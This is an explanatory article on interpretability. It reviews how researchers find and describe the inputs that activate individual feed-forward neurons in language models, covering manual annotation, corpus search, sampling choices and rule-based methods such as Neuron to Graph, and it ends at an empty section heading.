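# Can the input patterns that a language model's neurons respond to be found automatically?

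## Memory units, and how their patterns were found by hand

Automated neuron description is a branch of interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. It uses programs, and lately other language models, to find the inputs that make a single neuron in a language model respond and to describe in words what those inputs have in common. Training adjusts the model's weights until the model predicts text well, but nobody decides in advance what each neuron will do, so researchers have to find out afterwards what it responds to. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) counted 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model by present standards.

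Much of this work builds on *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (online 2020, published 2021), in which Geva, Schuster and colleagues argued that a language model's feed-forward layers work like a memory. They had graduate students read through text to find out what activates 160 of the units in those layers.

### The feed-forward layer as a memory

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers each have two parts. Self-attention lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions, so the vector at the last word of a phrase comes to carry information about the whole phrase. The feed-forward layer then processes the vector at each position separately.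 Each part adds its result to the vector it received, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next.

Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, yet most earlier analysis had gone to self-attention. Geva and colleagues write the feed-forward layer, leaving out some constants, as

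FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the incoming vector, K and V are two tables of learned weights with the same number of rows, and f is a simple function applied to one number at a time. In the model studied, f is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Each row of K is a key, the row of V with the same number is its value, and the two make up one memory unit.

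An example with vectors of only two numbers shows what happens. Let x = (1, 2), and let the layer have two units. The first has the key (0.5, 1) and the value (2, 0), the second the key (1, −1) and the value (0, 3). The layer multiplies x with each key, number by number, and adds up the products:

- first unit: 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5, which ReLU leaves at 2.5
- second unit: 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, which ReLU turns into 0

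The results, 2.5 and 0, are the activations of the two units (Geva and colleagues call them memory coefficients). The layer multiplies each unit's value by its activation and adds the products, which gives 2.5 × (2, 0) + 0 × (0, 3) = (5, 0). Only the first value contributes to this sum. With the input (2, 0), the activations would be 1 and 2, so both values would contribute. The key therefore determines when a unit responds and how strongly, and the value is the fixed vector that the unit's activation scales.

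The comparison with memory comes from an older design, the neural memory of 2015, whose formula is the same except for f. There f is a softmax, which makes the coefficients add up to one, so one unit's coefficient can rise only if others fall. ReLU sets no such limit, so any number of units can be active together. Based on the similarity between the two formulas, Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the text so far, and that the matching value represents the tokens likely to follow it.

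A layer adds together the outputs of many memory units instead of looking up one entry at a time. When Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 passages through their model, a typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 units in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token differed from the top-ranked token of every unit in it. Knowing what one unit responds to therefore explains only one of the hundreds of terms in the sum.

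Most of the literature calls these units neurons. From here on, "neuron" means one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer, with its key and value.

### Gated neurons and their two poles

The ReLU neuron is by now a historical type. Recent models mostly use gated neurons, which read their input through two weight vectors, a gate vector g and a linear vector u, and multiply the two readings:

activation = SiLU(x · g) · (x · u)

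SiLU, also called Swish, is a smoothed version of ReLU, defined as SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A gated layer that uses SiLU is called SwiGLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined twelve models from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Gemma families. All use SwiGLU except the Gemma models, which use a close variant, GeGLU. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) treats the SwiGLU gate as the default in modern feed-forward layers and describes it as roughly linear for large positive readings. A SwiGLU layer still adds up value vectors, each scaled by an activation, so it keeps the key-value form, but each key is now a pair of vectors.

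A gated neuron can therefore be strongly active with either sign, whereas a ReLU neuron is either off or positive, and this difference matters when trying to find out what a neuron responds to. With x = (1, 2) again and g = (0.5, 1), the gate reading is 2.5, and SiLU(2.5) is about 2.31. If u = (−1, 1), the linear reading is 1 and the activation is about 2.31. If u = (1, −1), the linear reading is −1 and the activation is about −2.31, so the neuron subtracts its value from the residual stream instead of adding it.

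Each sign is one pole of the neuron. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, counts "neuron poles" rather than neurons in an essay that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*. The two poles are often related. Choi and colleagues, who collected separate sets of text for the two signs, show a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose most negative activations fall on places on the American West coast, such as Portland and Puget Sound, while its positive side includes mentions of the East coast. Which pole is positive is an accident of training because, as Gerstner and Schütze point out, flipping the signs of both u and the value leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

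SiLU gives a small negative output for negative readings, dipping to about −0.28 before it returns to zero. A neuron whose gate reading is somewhat negative therefore still has a small effect, with the sign reversed. The gate and linear readings can each be positive or negative, and two of the four combinations give a positive activation.

Gerstner and Schütze (2026) show that this can matter in practice with *GLUScope*, a tool for browsing text examples under each combination. Their example is a neuron in the last layer of the model OLMo-7B whose value vector points towards the token "again" and whose two reading vectors both point roughly the opposite way. Because the reading vectors are similar, one would expect the two readings to share a sign and the activation to be mostly positive. But over a sample of some 20 million tokens, 67.7% of the activations had a positive gate reading and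 a negative linear one. The strongest activations with both readings positive fell on words like "door" and "volcanoes", and Gerstner and Schütze could see no pattern in them. They could tell what the neuron does only from the 17.34% of cases where both readings were negative. In the strongest of these, "again" is a likely next word, for instance after "once", and the neuron makes it even more likely. Someone who looked only at the largest positive and largest negative activations would have missed this. This is a single neuron that they selected for display, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

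### Reading the top 25 prefixes

These complications did not arise in the 2021 study, because each of its neurons had one key and one sign. Geva and colleagues used an existing language model with 16 layers and 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, so the model has 65,536 keys. They drew ten keys at random from each layer, 160 in all.

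They then split the training text into sentences and ran the model on every prefix of every sentence. A prefix is the sentence up to a given token, so "I love dogs" yields "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each of the 160 neurons, they computed the activation at the end of every prefix and kept the 25 prefixes where it was highest. They used training text because they assumed that whatever pattern a neuron stores comes from examples the model was trained on.

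Graduate students in natural language processing read these lists. For each neuron, a student looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes and described each pattern in words. The student also classed each pattern as shallow (a recurring word or phrase) or semantic (a recurring topic), and marked which patterns each prefix contained. A prefix could have several patterns or none.

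The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes contained at least one of the patterns. Some of the patterns that Geva and colleagues print:

| Layer | Neuron | Pattern, in the annotators' terms | Kind | One of the prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 449 | Ends with "substitutes" | shallow | "Two weeks later, he came off the substitutes" |
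| 6 | 2546 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" | both | "Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base" |
| 10 | 2997 | A "part of" relation | semantic | "He was also a part of the Indian delegation" |
| 13 | 2989 | Ends with a time range | semantic | "Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until" |
| 16 | 1935 | TV shows | semantic | "Time shifting viewing added 57 percent to the episode's" |

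The examples follow the trend in the whole sample. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, where the prefixes often shared their last word. Layers 10 to 16 had more semantic patterns, in which the prefixes came from similar contexts but had no obvious wording in common. Earlier studies of other language models had also found surface features in lower layers and meaning in higher ones.

Because the students had used their own judgement to classify patterns as shallow or semantic, Geva and colleagues added a test that didn't rely on human judgement. They sampled 1,600 neurons, 100 per layer, and took the 50 prefixes that activated each neuron most. They deleted the first token, the last token or a random token from each prefix and measured how much the activation changed. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first. This effect was smaller in the upper layers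 than in the lower ones, which is consistent with upper neurons depending less on a particular final word.

That is decent support for the trend across layers, and it comes from changing the input and measuring the neuron's response, whereas the annotation relied only on reading. But it doesn't test the individual descriptions. If a student wrote that a neuron responds to prefixes ending in "substitutes", deleting the last token can show that the neuron depends on the final word. We would have to swap in "replacements" to find out whether the neuron responds just as well to that word.

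### The "press" neuron

Geva and colleagues print the complete list of 25 prefixes for only one neuron, neuron 895 of layer 5, so the method is easiest to judge from that example. The student found two patterns in the list. The first, "Ends with the word 'press'", is shallow and covers 21 prefixes, including "It requires players to press" and "At the post-match press". The second, "Press/news related", is semantic and covers four. Three of those four also end in "press", such as "Groening told the press", and the fourth ends in "news". The remaining three prefixes fit neither pattern.

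Of this neuron's 25 prefixes, 22 (88%) have a label, a larger share than for most neurons in the sample. It has two patterns, which is fewer than average. The first description is hard to doubt, because almost every prefix on the list ends in the same uncommon word.

The rest of the annotation is less reliable. The student gave the news label to "Groening told the press" but not to a prefix in which a games studio's staff told the "gaming press" something, nor to "In the buildup to the game, the press". On a plain reading, ten of the 21 prefixes ending in "press" concern journalists or press conferences, ten use the word as a verb, and one refers to a wrestling hold. If the student had applied the news label to all ten about journalists or press conferences, it would have covered eleven prefixes, including the one about "news", instead of the published four. The neuron might then seem to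 respond to the word in any sense but favour one, or the mixture might only reflect how often Wikipedia uses each sense, and the list is not enough to tell which.

Two of the three unlabelled prefixes end in "switched", a possible further pattern that was one example short of the required three. The other reads "Space Gun was well received by the video game", where a natural next word is "press". Perhaps the neuron also responds when "press" is about to come, though one prefix is weak evidence for that. The list also contains "She decides not to press" twice, once with a capital letter and once without. Near-duplicates like these can help a pattern reach the minimum of three without adding new evidence for it.

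### What the procedure left untested

Each neuron had only one annotator, so the study doesn't measure how much annotators would agree. The uneven labels for "press" suggest that two annotators might often have disagreed about the semantic patterns.

The students also read only the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most strongly. If a typical passage activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, the average neuron is active on the same share of passages, which is at least ten million prefixes in a corpus of 100 million tokens. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for focusing on the strongest activations. It found that the neurons of a current gated model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, exert most of their influence at the extremes, above the 97th percentile of activation or below the 3rd. The older model may not have behaved the same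 way, but even if it did, the top 3% of 100 million prefixes would be three million.

No one also checked text on which the neuron does not activate. "Ends with the word 'press'" is true of the top prefixes, but a corpus of this size must contain a great many other prefixes with that ending, and the annotation does not show whether the neuron responds to most of them or only to a few. If it responds to only a few, the description is far too broad, even though it fits every example on the list.

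The same gap affects the count of patterns. Geva and colleagues set the minimum at three because they thought it unlikely that three of 25 randomly drawn sentences would share a pattern. This is right for rare patterns but not for common ones. About one token in twenty in English is "the", so three or more of 25 random prefixes will end in "the" roughly 13% of the time. A topic that takes up a tenth of the corpus would reach the minimum in nearly half of all random draws. Chance cannot produce 21 endings in "press", but some of the 3.6 patterns per neuron may be ones that random Wikipedia sentences would also show. Geva and colleagues could have estimated how many by mixing in a few lists of random prefixes without telling the students.

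With an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, it is also unclear whether one neuron's patterns are related. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several patterns that seem unrelated. The often-cited example, retold in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, is a neuron in an image model that fired for the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. Researchers disagree about how many neurons are really like this. One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping sets of neurons. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, this can arise in training when each concept appears only rarely in the data.

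Researchers who accept the hypothesis think single neurons are the wrong thing to describe, and many have turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to convert a model's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at any moment, and to reconstruct the activations from those features. It has much the same form as a feed-forward layer, with one set of weights to detect each feature and another to write it back. Work on neurons has also continued. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders.

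A later inspection by hand found patterns in a much smaller share of neurons than the 2021 study, which had found at least one pattern for each of its 160 neurons. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) took 50 random neurons from one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B and mixed them with features from other sources, including 50 from a sparse autoencoder. One author read the ten top texts for each without knowing its source. Six of the neurons responded to something superficial, such as a particular word, eight responded to a broader concept, and the remaining 36 showed no clear pattern.

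The sparse autoencoder's features, which are designed to be easier to interpret, did no better than the neurons, with 35 of 50 showing no clear pattern. This suggests that Ye and colleagues applied a strict standard, not that neurons had become more obscure since the earlier study. They required a clear pattern in ten texts, whereas Geva and colleagues accepted anything that recurred in three of 25. Gemma's neurons are also gated, and Ye and colleagues drew their texts only from places where the activation was above zero, so they did not examine what made each neuron's activation negative. Still, the gap between every neuron and 14 out of 50 is large. The number of neurons with a recognisable pattern depends heavily on what the reader counts as a pattern, and neither study tested whether its readers' descriptions could predict anything about text they had not seen.

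Geva and colleagues covered about one neuron in 410 of a model that was small even then. The top 25 prefixes for every neuron would have totaled about 1.6 million. In their closing section, they suggested that future studies might develop interpretability methods by automating the identification of patterns.

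## Collecting the text that activates a neuron

The work was already partly automated in 2021, when a program searched the corpus to produce the lists of prefixes that the students read. Most automated methods still start with such a search. Extending it from 160 neurons to all of them is mostly bookkeeping, since a model computes every activation anyway when it processes a text.

### Keeping a running list

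The program goes through the corpus once:

1. Give every neuron an empty list with room for k entries, say 25.
2. Run the subject model (the model under study) on the next text.
3. For each neuron, find the token in that text where its activation is highest.
4. If the list has room, or if this activation is higher than the lowest one on it, enter the activation, the token's position and the surrounding text. If the list was already full, drop the lowest entry.
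5. Go back to step 2 until the corpus runs out.

Suppose k is 3 and a neuron's highest activations in the first five texts are 2.1, 0.4, 3.0, 1.7 and 2.6. After three texts, the list holds 3.0, 2.1 and 0.4. Then 1.7 replaces 0.4, and 2.6 replaces 1.7, which leaves 3.0, 2.6 and 2.1. Sorting all five numbers and keeping the top three would give the same result. An entry that drops off the list can never return, so the program can discard it.

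Keeping a list of 25 entries for each neuron takes far less storage than keeping every activation. A corpus of 10 million tokens produces about 4.6 trillion activations across all the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which take up some nine terabytes at two bytes each. The lists hold 11.5 million entries in total. They also change less often as the search goes on. If the corpus consists of 39,000 texts in random order, a typical neuron's list changes only about 210 times.

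The marker token that many models put at the start of every text needs special treatment, because a search that includes it could return 25 copies of the same uninformative token. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and found that this marker accounted for most of the activations of many neurons. They excluded it when identifying which tokens activate a neuron.

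### The choice of corpus

Researchers have searched different corpora, even for the same model. A survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, lists three studies that described neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. One used chat logs and web pages, another used the Pile, which mixes many kinds of text, and the third used C4, a collection of cleaned web pages.

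A 2021 experiment suggests that the choice of corpus could change how a neuron is described. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran one model over four corpora: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and sentences from online novels. The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, characters pulled a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Anyone who had searched only one of these corpora would have reached a clear but probably wrong description of the neuron.

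To find out how common this was, two annotators read each list of ten top sentences, with lists of random sentences mixed in. Both saw a pattern in 20 of the 25 lists from neurons and in four of the 29 random lists. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the patterns depend on the corpus, because Geva and colleagues' students found 3.6 patterns per neuron within a single corpus. Comparing two halves of the same corpus would have helped show how much the patterns vary without a change of corpus.

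A second test, which did not depend on annotators, is more convincing. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences of a corpus by activation, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% showed it in all four corpora. Chance would produce almost none, so some relationships between a neuron and a word do hold in all four corpora, but most hold only in some.

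Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together and each corpus in its own region. The ten sentences of a corpus that lie furthest in any direction are therefore often close to each other, and share a topic for that reason alone. When Bolukbasi and colleagues replaced neurons with random directions, both annotators still saw a pattern in 27 of 33 lists. Unusual sentences also recur across lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. However, the effect remained after the researchers removed the most unusual tenth of the sentences.

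Merging the corpora would not have helped much. For a given neuron and pair of corpora, the activation ranges of the two top-ten lists overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, a merged top ten would have come entirely from one corpus. It seems better to keep a separate list for each corpus and see whether the descriptions agree.

The "neurons" in this study are the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector for a token that stands for the whole sentence, not the hidden units of a feed-forward layer. Voita and colleagues argue that the function f encourages meaningful features to line up with single feed-forward neurons, because it acts on each neuron separately. The result for random directions may therefore not hold for feed-forward neurons. Relying on one corpus is still a risk, because no search can return a kind of text that the corpus lacks.

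More recently, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) tested an automated system for describing the features of sparse autoencoders on both the Pile and RedPajama, a web corpus. The descriptions predicted whether a feature activates on a text about equally well with either corpus. The median score was 0.76 with the Pile and 0.74 with RedPajama, where guessing gives about 0.5. But two corpora can produce different descriptions that score equally well. For example, song titles might predict neuron 221's activations very well on Quora, while dates might do so on Wikipedia.

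### Neurons that never activate

For some neurons, the search finds no activating text. Voita and colleagues ran the OPT models on over 20 million tokens of varied text, including Wikipedia, code, legal documents and medical abstracts. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated. These neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. The model with 350 million parameters, which normalises its vectors at a different point from the others, had no such neurons.

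Voita and colleagues call these neurons dead but point out that some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data. A neuron that activated at random on one token in seven million would have about a 6% chance of never activating in a run of 20 million tokens, yet it would have activated some 26,000 times over the 180 billion tokens of OPT's training data. Real patterns also cluster in particular kinds of text, which makes them easier to miss.

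The share of units that appear dead can depend heavily on which text is searched and how long the stretches of text are. Paulo and colleagues used an autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer, made for Google's Gemma 2 9B. On 10 million tokens of RedPajama, cut into stretches of 256 tokens, 15% of the features never activated. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the autoencoder, 5% never did. On the Pile, which is closer to the training data, the share was only 1% even with 256-token stretches.

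Short stretches of text can also hide neurons that respond to position. Voita and colleagues found neurons that activate at certain distances from the start of a text, whatever the text contains. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten such neurons divide the 2,048 positions among them. A search that uses stretches of 256 tokens would class a neuron as dead if it activates only after position 256. For a neuron that activates earlier, the search would return texts with nothing in common, and only the recorded token positions would reveal the pattern.

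A gated neuron is almost never completely off, because SiLU outputs exactly zero only when its input is exactly zero. Its list therefore always fills up, and even a neuron whose activation stays very small gets 25 top texts, so readers need to see the activations next to the texts. Any count of dead neurons in such a model also depends on a chosen threshold.

### Strongest examples or the whole range

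Since the top 25 are a small part of what activates a neuron, the program can also collect a random sample in the same pass. It keeps the first m activating tokens, then gives each later one, the nth, a probability of m/n of replacing a random entry, so that every activating token is equally likely to be in the final sample. To cover weak and strong activations evenly, the program can draw a large sample this way, sort it by activation, and take the same number from each tenth. OpenAI, which had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023, published for each neuron the texts that activated it most strongly, random samples from several bands of activation, and a completely random sample.

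Paulo and colleagues tested how this affects the explainer, the language model that writes the description. For each of more than 500 autoencoder features, they normally showed the explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens. They scored every description on 100 excerpts that activated the feature (ten from each tenth of its activations) and 100 that did not. The table gives median scores on three tests: whether a second model could identify the excerpts that activate the feature, whether it could identify those with the correct tokens marked, and how well a numerical measure of similarity in meaning separated activating excerpts from the rest.

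| Excerpts shown to the explainer | Whole excerpts | Marked tokens | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each tenth | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The differences are small compared with the variation between features, and the third test reverses the order. The kind of error changed more clearly. Descriptions based on the strongest excerpts were narrower. They were better at ruling out text that leaves the feature inactive, but worse at recognising text that activates it weakly. The scoring also favours the wider samples, since 90 of the 100 activating excerpts come from below the top tenth. Paulo and colleagues note that testing only on the strongest excerpts would not have revealed the weakness of the narrow descriptions.

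In two of their examples, the wider sample improved one explanation and worsened the other. For the first feature, the strongest excerpts led to a description about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. The wider sample showed that the feature also responds to "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the score on whole excerpts rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The second feature responds most strongly to passages about food, often leftovers. The explainer identified this from the strongest excerpts and scored 0.89. Given the wider sample, it described tokens that come before or after prepositions and articles, and scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

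There is no obvious way to tell in advance which of these a new neuron will resemble. But scoring is automatic, so a program could write a description from each kind of sample and keep the one that scores higher. I expect vague descriptions to be a bigger problem for neurons than for these features, most of which are active on less than 0.1% of the text. A random sample from a neuron active on a tenth of all tokens is likely to be far more mixed. Whether the weak activations affect the model's output is a separate question.

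The number and length of the excerpts mattered less. Raising the number from 10 to 40 increased the score on whole excerpts from 0.71 to 0.74, and using 60 brought no further gain. Changing the length had little effect on average. But an activation can depend on anything earlier in the text, and Paulo and colleagues expect 32-token excerpts to fail for features that depend on longer passages.

### Adding text that leaves the neuron inactive

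All the text collected so far activates the neuron, so none of it can show that a description is too broad. Random text is the easiest to add, but it reveals only the crudest mistakes. For example, if the word "press" makes up one token in 10,000, a hundred random excerpts of 32 tokens would contain it 0.3 times on average. They would show that the "press" neuron doesn't respond to most English text, but probably not whether it responds to every "press" or only to some.

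That requires near misses, such as excerpts that contain "press" but don't activate the neuron. The program can find them by searching the corpus for words from the top list and keeping the places where the activation is low. Paulo and colleagues used random text in their own scoring, but they acknowledge the problem and suggest taking counterexamples from text that activates similar features.

### A list for each pole

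Many definitions still assume that a neuron's activation has only one sign. Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as activated when its activation is positive, which works for ReLU but ignores the negative activations of gated neurons. Gerstner and Schütze examined both signs and describe a neuron in OLMo-7B that makes "when" more likely as the next word if its activation is strongly negative, and less likely if it is positive. A search for positive activations alone would miss the texts where this neuron makes "when" more likely.

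Ranking activations by absolute value doesn't solve the problem either, because it can miss the weaker pole. For many of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined, one pole reached much larger values than the other. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes an extreme case, a neuron whose highest activations, between 3.5 and 3.9, fall on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced".

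*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that the neuron's lowest readings, between −7.2 and −6.4, fall mostly on "is" and "are". A single list ranked by absolute value would contain no verbs of speech. These readings are from before the model applies GELU, a function much like SiLU that maps such low values to almost zero, so "is" and "are" switch this neuron off. In a gated neuron, a large negative activation would affect the output.

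Two lists, one for the highest and one for the lowest activations, seem to cover the strong activations of most gated neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that these activations fall into two groups, both with a positive gate reading, one with a positive linear reading and the other with a negative one. It describes negative gate readings as uncommon in most neurons, so the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B seems to be an exception.

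Uncommon readings can still matter. In an experiment in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), setting only the negative readings of a small, unusual group of neurons to zero before the activation function made the models much worse at grammar. The same change to many more ordinary neurons did little harm. SiLU's output for negative readings is small, so the texts that produce those readings will rarely reach either list.

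## Reducing the text to rules a program can check

Once a program has collected the text that activates a neuron, someone still has to work out what the examples have in common. One way to automate this is to express the pattern as a rule that a program can check against new text, such as "ends with the word 'press'". A description like "press/news related" doesn't qualify, because applying it requires judging what counts as news. Feldhus and Kopf point out that if a second language model does the judging, a high score may reflect that model's skill rather than the quality of the description. Matching text against an explicit rule avoids this problem.

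### Fixed lists of tokens

The simplest rule is a short list of tokens. The neuron activates if the current token is on the list and stays silent otherwise. Voita and colleagues searched the OPT models for neurons like this, using over five million tokens of text. A neuron counted as a token detector if it passed three tests:

1. Between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
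2. A token stays on the list only if the neuron activates at least 95% of the times the token occurs.
3. The tokens still on the list together account for at least 95% of the activations.

The second test supplies what the 2021 annotation lacked, because it counts the places where the token occurs and the neuron stays silent.

The largest model Voita and colleagues studied, with 66 billion parameters, has 5,351 token detectors. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". Together they cover more than 10,000 tokens, and the tokens covered in each layer are mostly different from those covered in the layers below. But this model has about 2.4 million neurons, so only about one in 440 is a token detector. The team also looked for neurons that detect pairs and triples of tokens, and again found that larger models had more specialised neurons.

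A program can test for other properties in the same way. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes several hundred automated tests that compare a neuron's activations with labels a program can compute, such as whether a token is all capitals or contains a digit. The most common type of neuron it reports responds to one word or part of a word. Others respond to a letter of the alphabet and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with that letter. The researchers wrote these tests after inspecting many neurons by hand. After finding a neuron that depended only on the previous token, they reran the tests with every label shifted by one position and found many more like it. Tests like these can find only the kinds of neuron that someone has thought to test for.

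### How Neuron to Graph builds a rule

In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) build each rule from texts that activate the neuron, so they don't need a list of candidate rules. The model they studied has six layers of 3,072 neurons each. It is a favourable test case because its activation function, SoLU, discourages many neurons in a layer from being active at once, which tends to produce neurons that respond to only one thing. For each neuron, they took the 20 texts, each 1,024 tokens long, that activated it most, built a rule from ten of them and kept the other ten for testing.

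One of their neurons activates on "except" when a word such as "everyone" comes before it. The procedure would run roughly as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Find the token with the highest activation and drop everything after it. Suppose this leaves "She invited everyone in the office except", with an activation of 4 on "except".
2. Start from "except" alone and put back the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation is at least half of what it was. "In the office except" gives only 0.6, but "everyone in the office except" gives 3.2, so the program stops there and discards "She invited".
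3. Replace each remaining context token in turn with a meaningless padding token. The token's importance is 1 minus the new activation divided by the old one. Without "everyone", the activation falls to 0.4, so the importance of "everyone" is 1 − 0.4/3.2 = 0.875. Without "office", it falls only to 3.1, which gives an importance of 0.03.
4. Ask DistilBERT, a small language model, for likely substitutes for each important context token, and keep the new texts whose activation is at least half of 3.2. "Everybody" might pass and "someone" might fail.
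5. Write each text backwards as a path. Here the path is "except", then three placeholders that match any token, then "everyone". Merge paths that start the same way into one branching graph, and store at the end of each path the activation it produced, as a fraction of the neuron's maximum.

The program predicts the activation at a token in a new text without using a language model. It looks for a path that starts with that token, then follows the path backwards through the text. If it reaches the end of a path, it returns the stored activation, or the highest one if several paths match. If no path matches, it returns zero.

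An earlier version of the work, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), treats a token as important if it scores above 0.75. It also gives the importance formula as shown above. *Neuron to Graph* swaps the numerator and denominator, which doesn't match its own explanation.

Two details of the procedure limit what the rules can cover. First, each placeholder stands for exactly one token, so the path above matches "everyone on the team except" but not "everyone except", which needs its own path. The drawings of the graphs leave out the placeholders, so they look more general than the rules the program applies. Second, DistilBERT suggests substitutes only for the context, not for "except" itself, so the program can't detect a response to "besides" unless one of the ten texts includes it.

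### How well the graphs predict

Foote and colleagues count a neuron as firing when its activation is above half its maximum. In the table, precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, and recall is the share of real firings that the rule predicted. They compared the graphs with two simpler rules built from the same ten texts. The token lookup ignores context and stores the highest activation seen for each token. The five-token lookup also requires the five preceding tokens to match exactly.

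| Layer | Graph: precision / recall | Token lookup: precision / recall | Five-token lookup: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 / 0.84 | 0.45 / 0.89 | 0.97 / 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.29 / 0.85 | 0.93 / 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.45 / 0.71 | 0.23 / 0.82 | 0.91 / 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.39 / 0.66 | 0.22 / 0.78 | 0.89 / 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.38 / 0.68 | 0.20 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.26 |

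The graphs have the best balance of precision and recall in every layer. They keep most of the token lookup's recall and are considerably more precise. But even in layer 0, about a third of the firings they predict don't happen, and in layer 5 more than 60% don't. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to neurons in later layers responding to more abstract concepts, which many different words can express and ten texts don't fully cover. These neurons also need much more context before they activate.

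The five-token lookup does better in the last layer, where more than a quarter of the firings in the test texts came after a sequence that also occurred word for word in the other ten texts. Foote and colleagues attribute this to later neurons needing longer and more specific context. The top texts of late neurons may also contain more boilerplate. One of the layer 3 neurons in *N2G*, for example, responds to software licences, which repeat the same wording. If boilerplate is the reason, the test set partly copies the training set, and some of the graphs' recall in the later layers comes from memorised phrases.

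The test also used only texts that activate the neuron strongly. These texts contain many tokens that don't activate it, so the test penalises rules that are far too broad. In ordinary text, though, a phrase that matches a rule is less likely to appear with whatever else the neuron needs to fire, so precision would probably be lower. The test also doesn't count weak activations as firings, a limitation that Foote and colleagues acknowledge.

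The method takes little compute. Building graphs for all 18,432 neurons took about 48 hours on a single Tesla T4, a modest graphics processor, or roughly nine seconds per neuron. The graphs are also easy to search and compare. A program that compared every pair found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly the same graph, including a neuron in layer 1 and one in layer 4 with identical graphs.

The researchers also searched for graphs in which the same token appears both as context and as the activating token, and found a neuron that seems to respond to any repeated sequence. The graph for this neuron is a list of apparently unrelated tokens, so the researchers had to recognise the repetition themselves. The graph also can't predict the neuron's response to a repeated phrase whose words are not on the list. A program could easily check whether the same words have occurred before, but Neuron to Graph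 can only build rules from particular tokens.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied an improved version of the method to autoencoder features, building each graph from up to 16 randomly chosen activations instead of the strongest ones. The paper describes the method as needing much less compute than descriptions written by a language model, but as less expressive. It used explicit rules partly out of concern that descriptions in words are often too broad, and that a scoring method based mostly on recall wouldn't reveal this.

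### Logical combinations of labelled concepts

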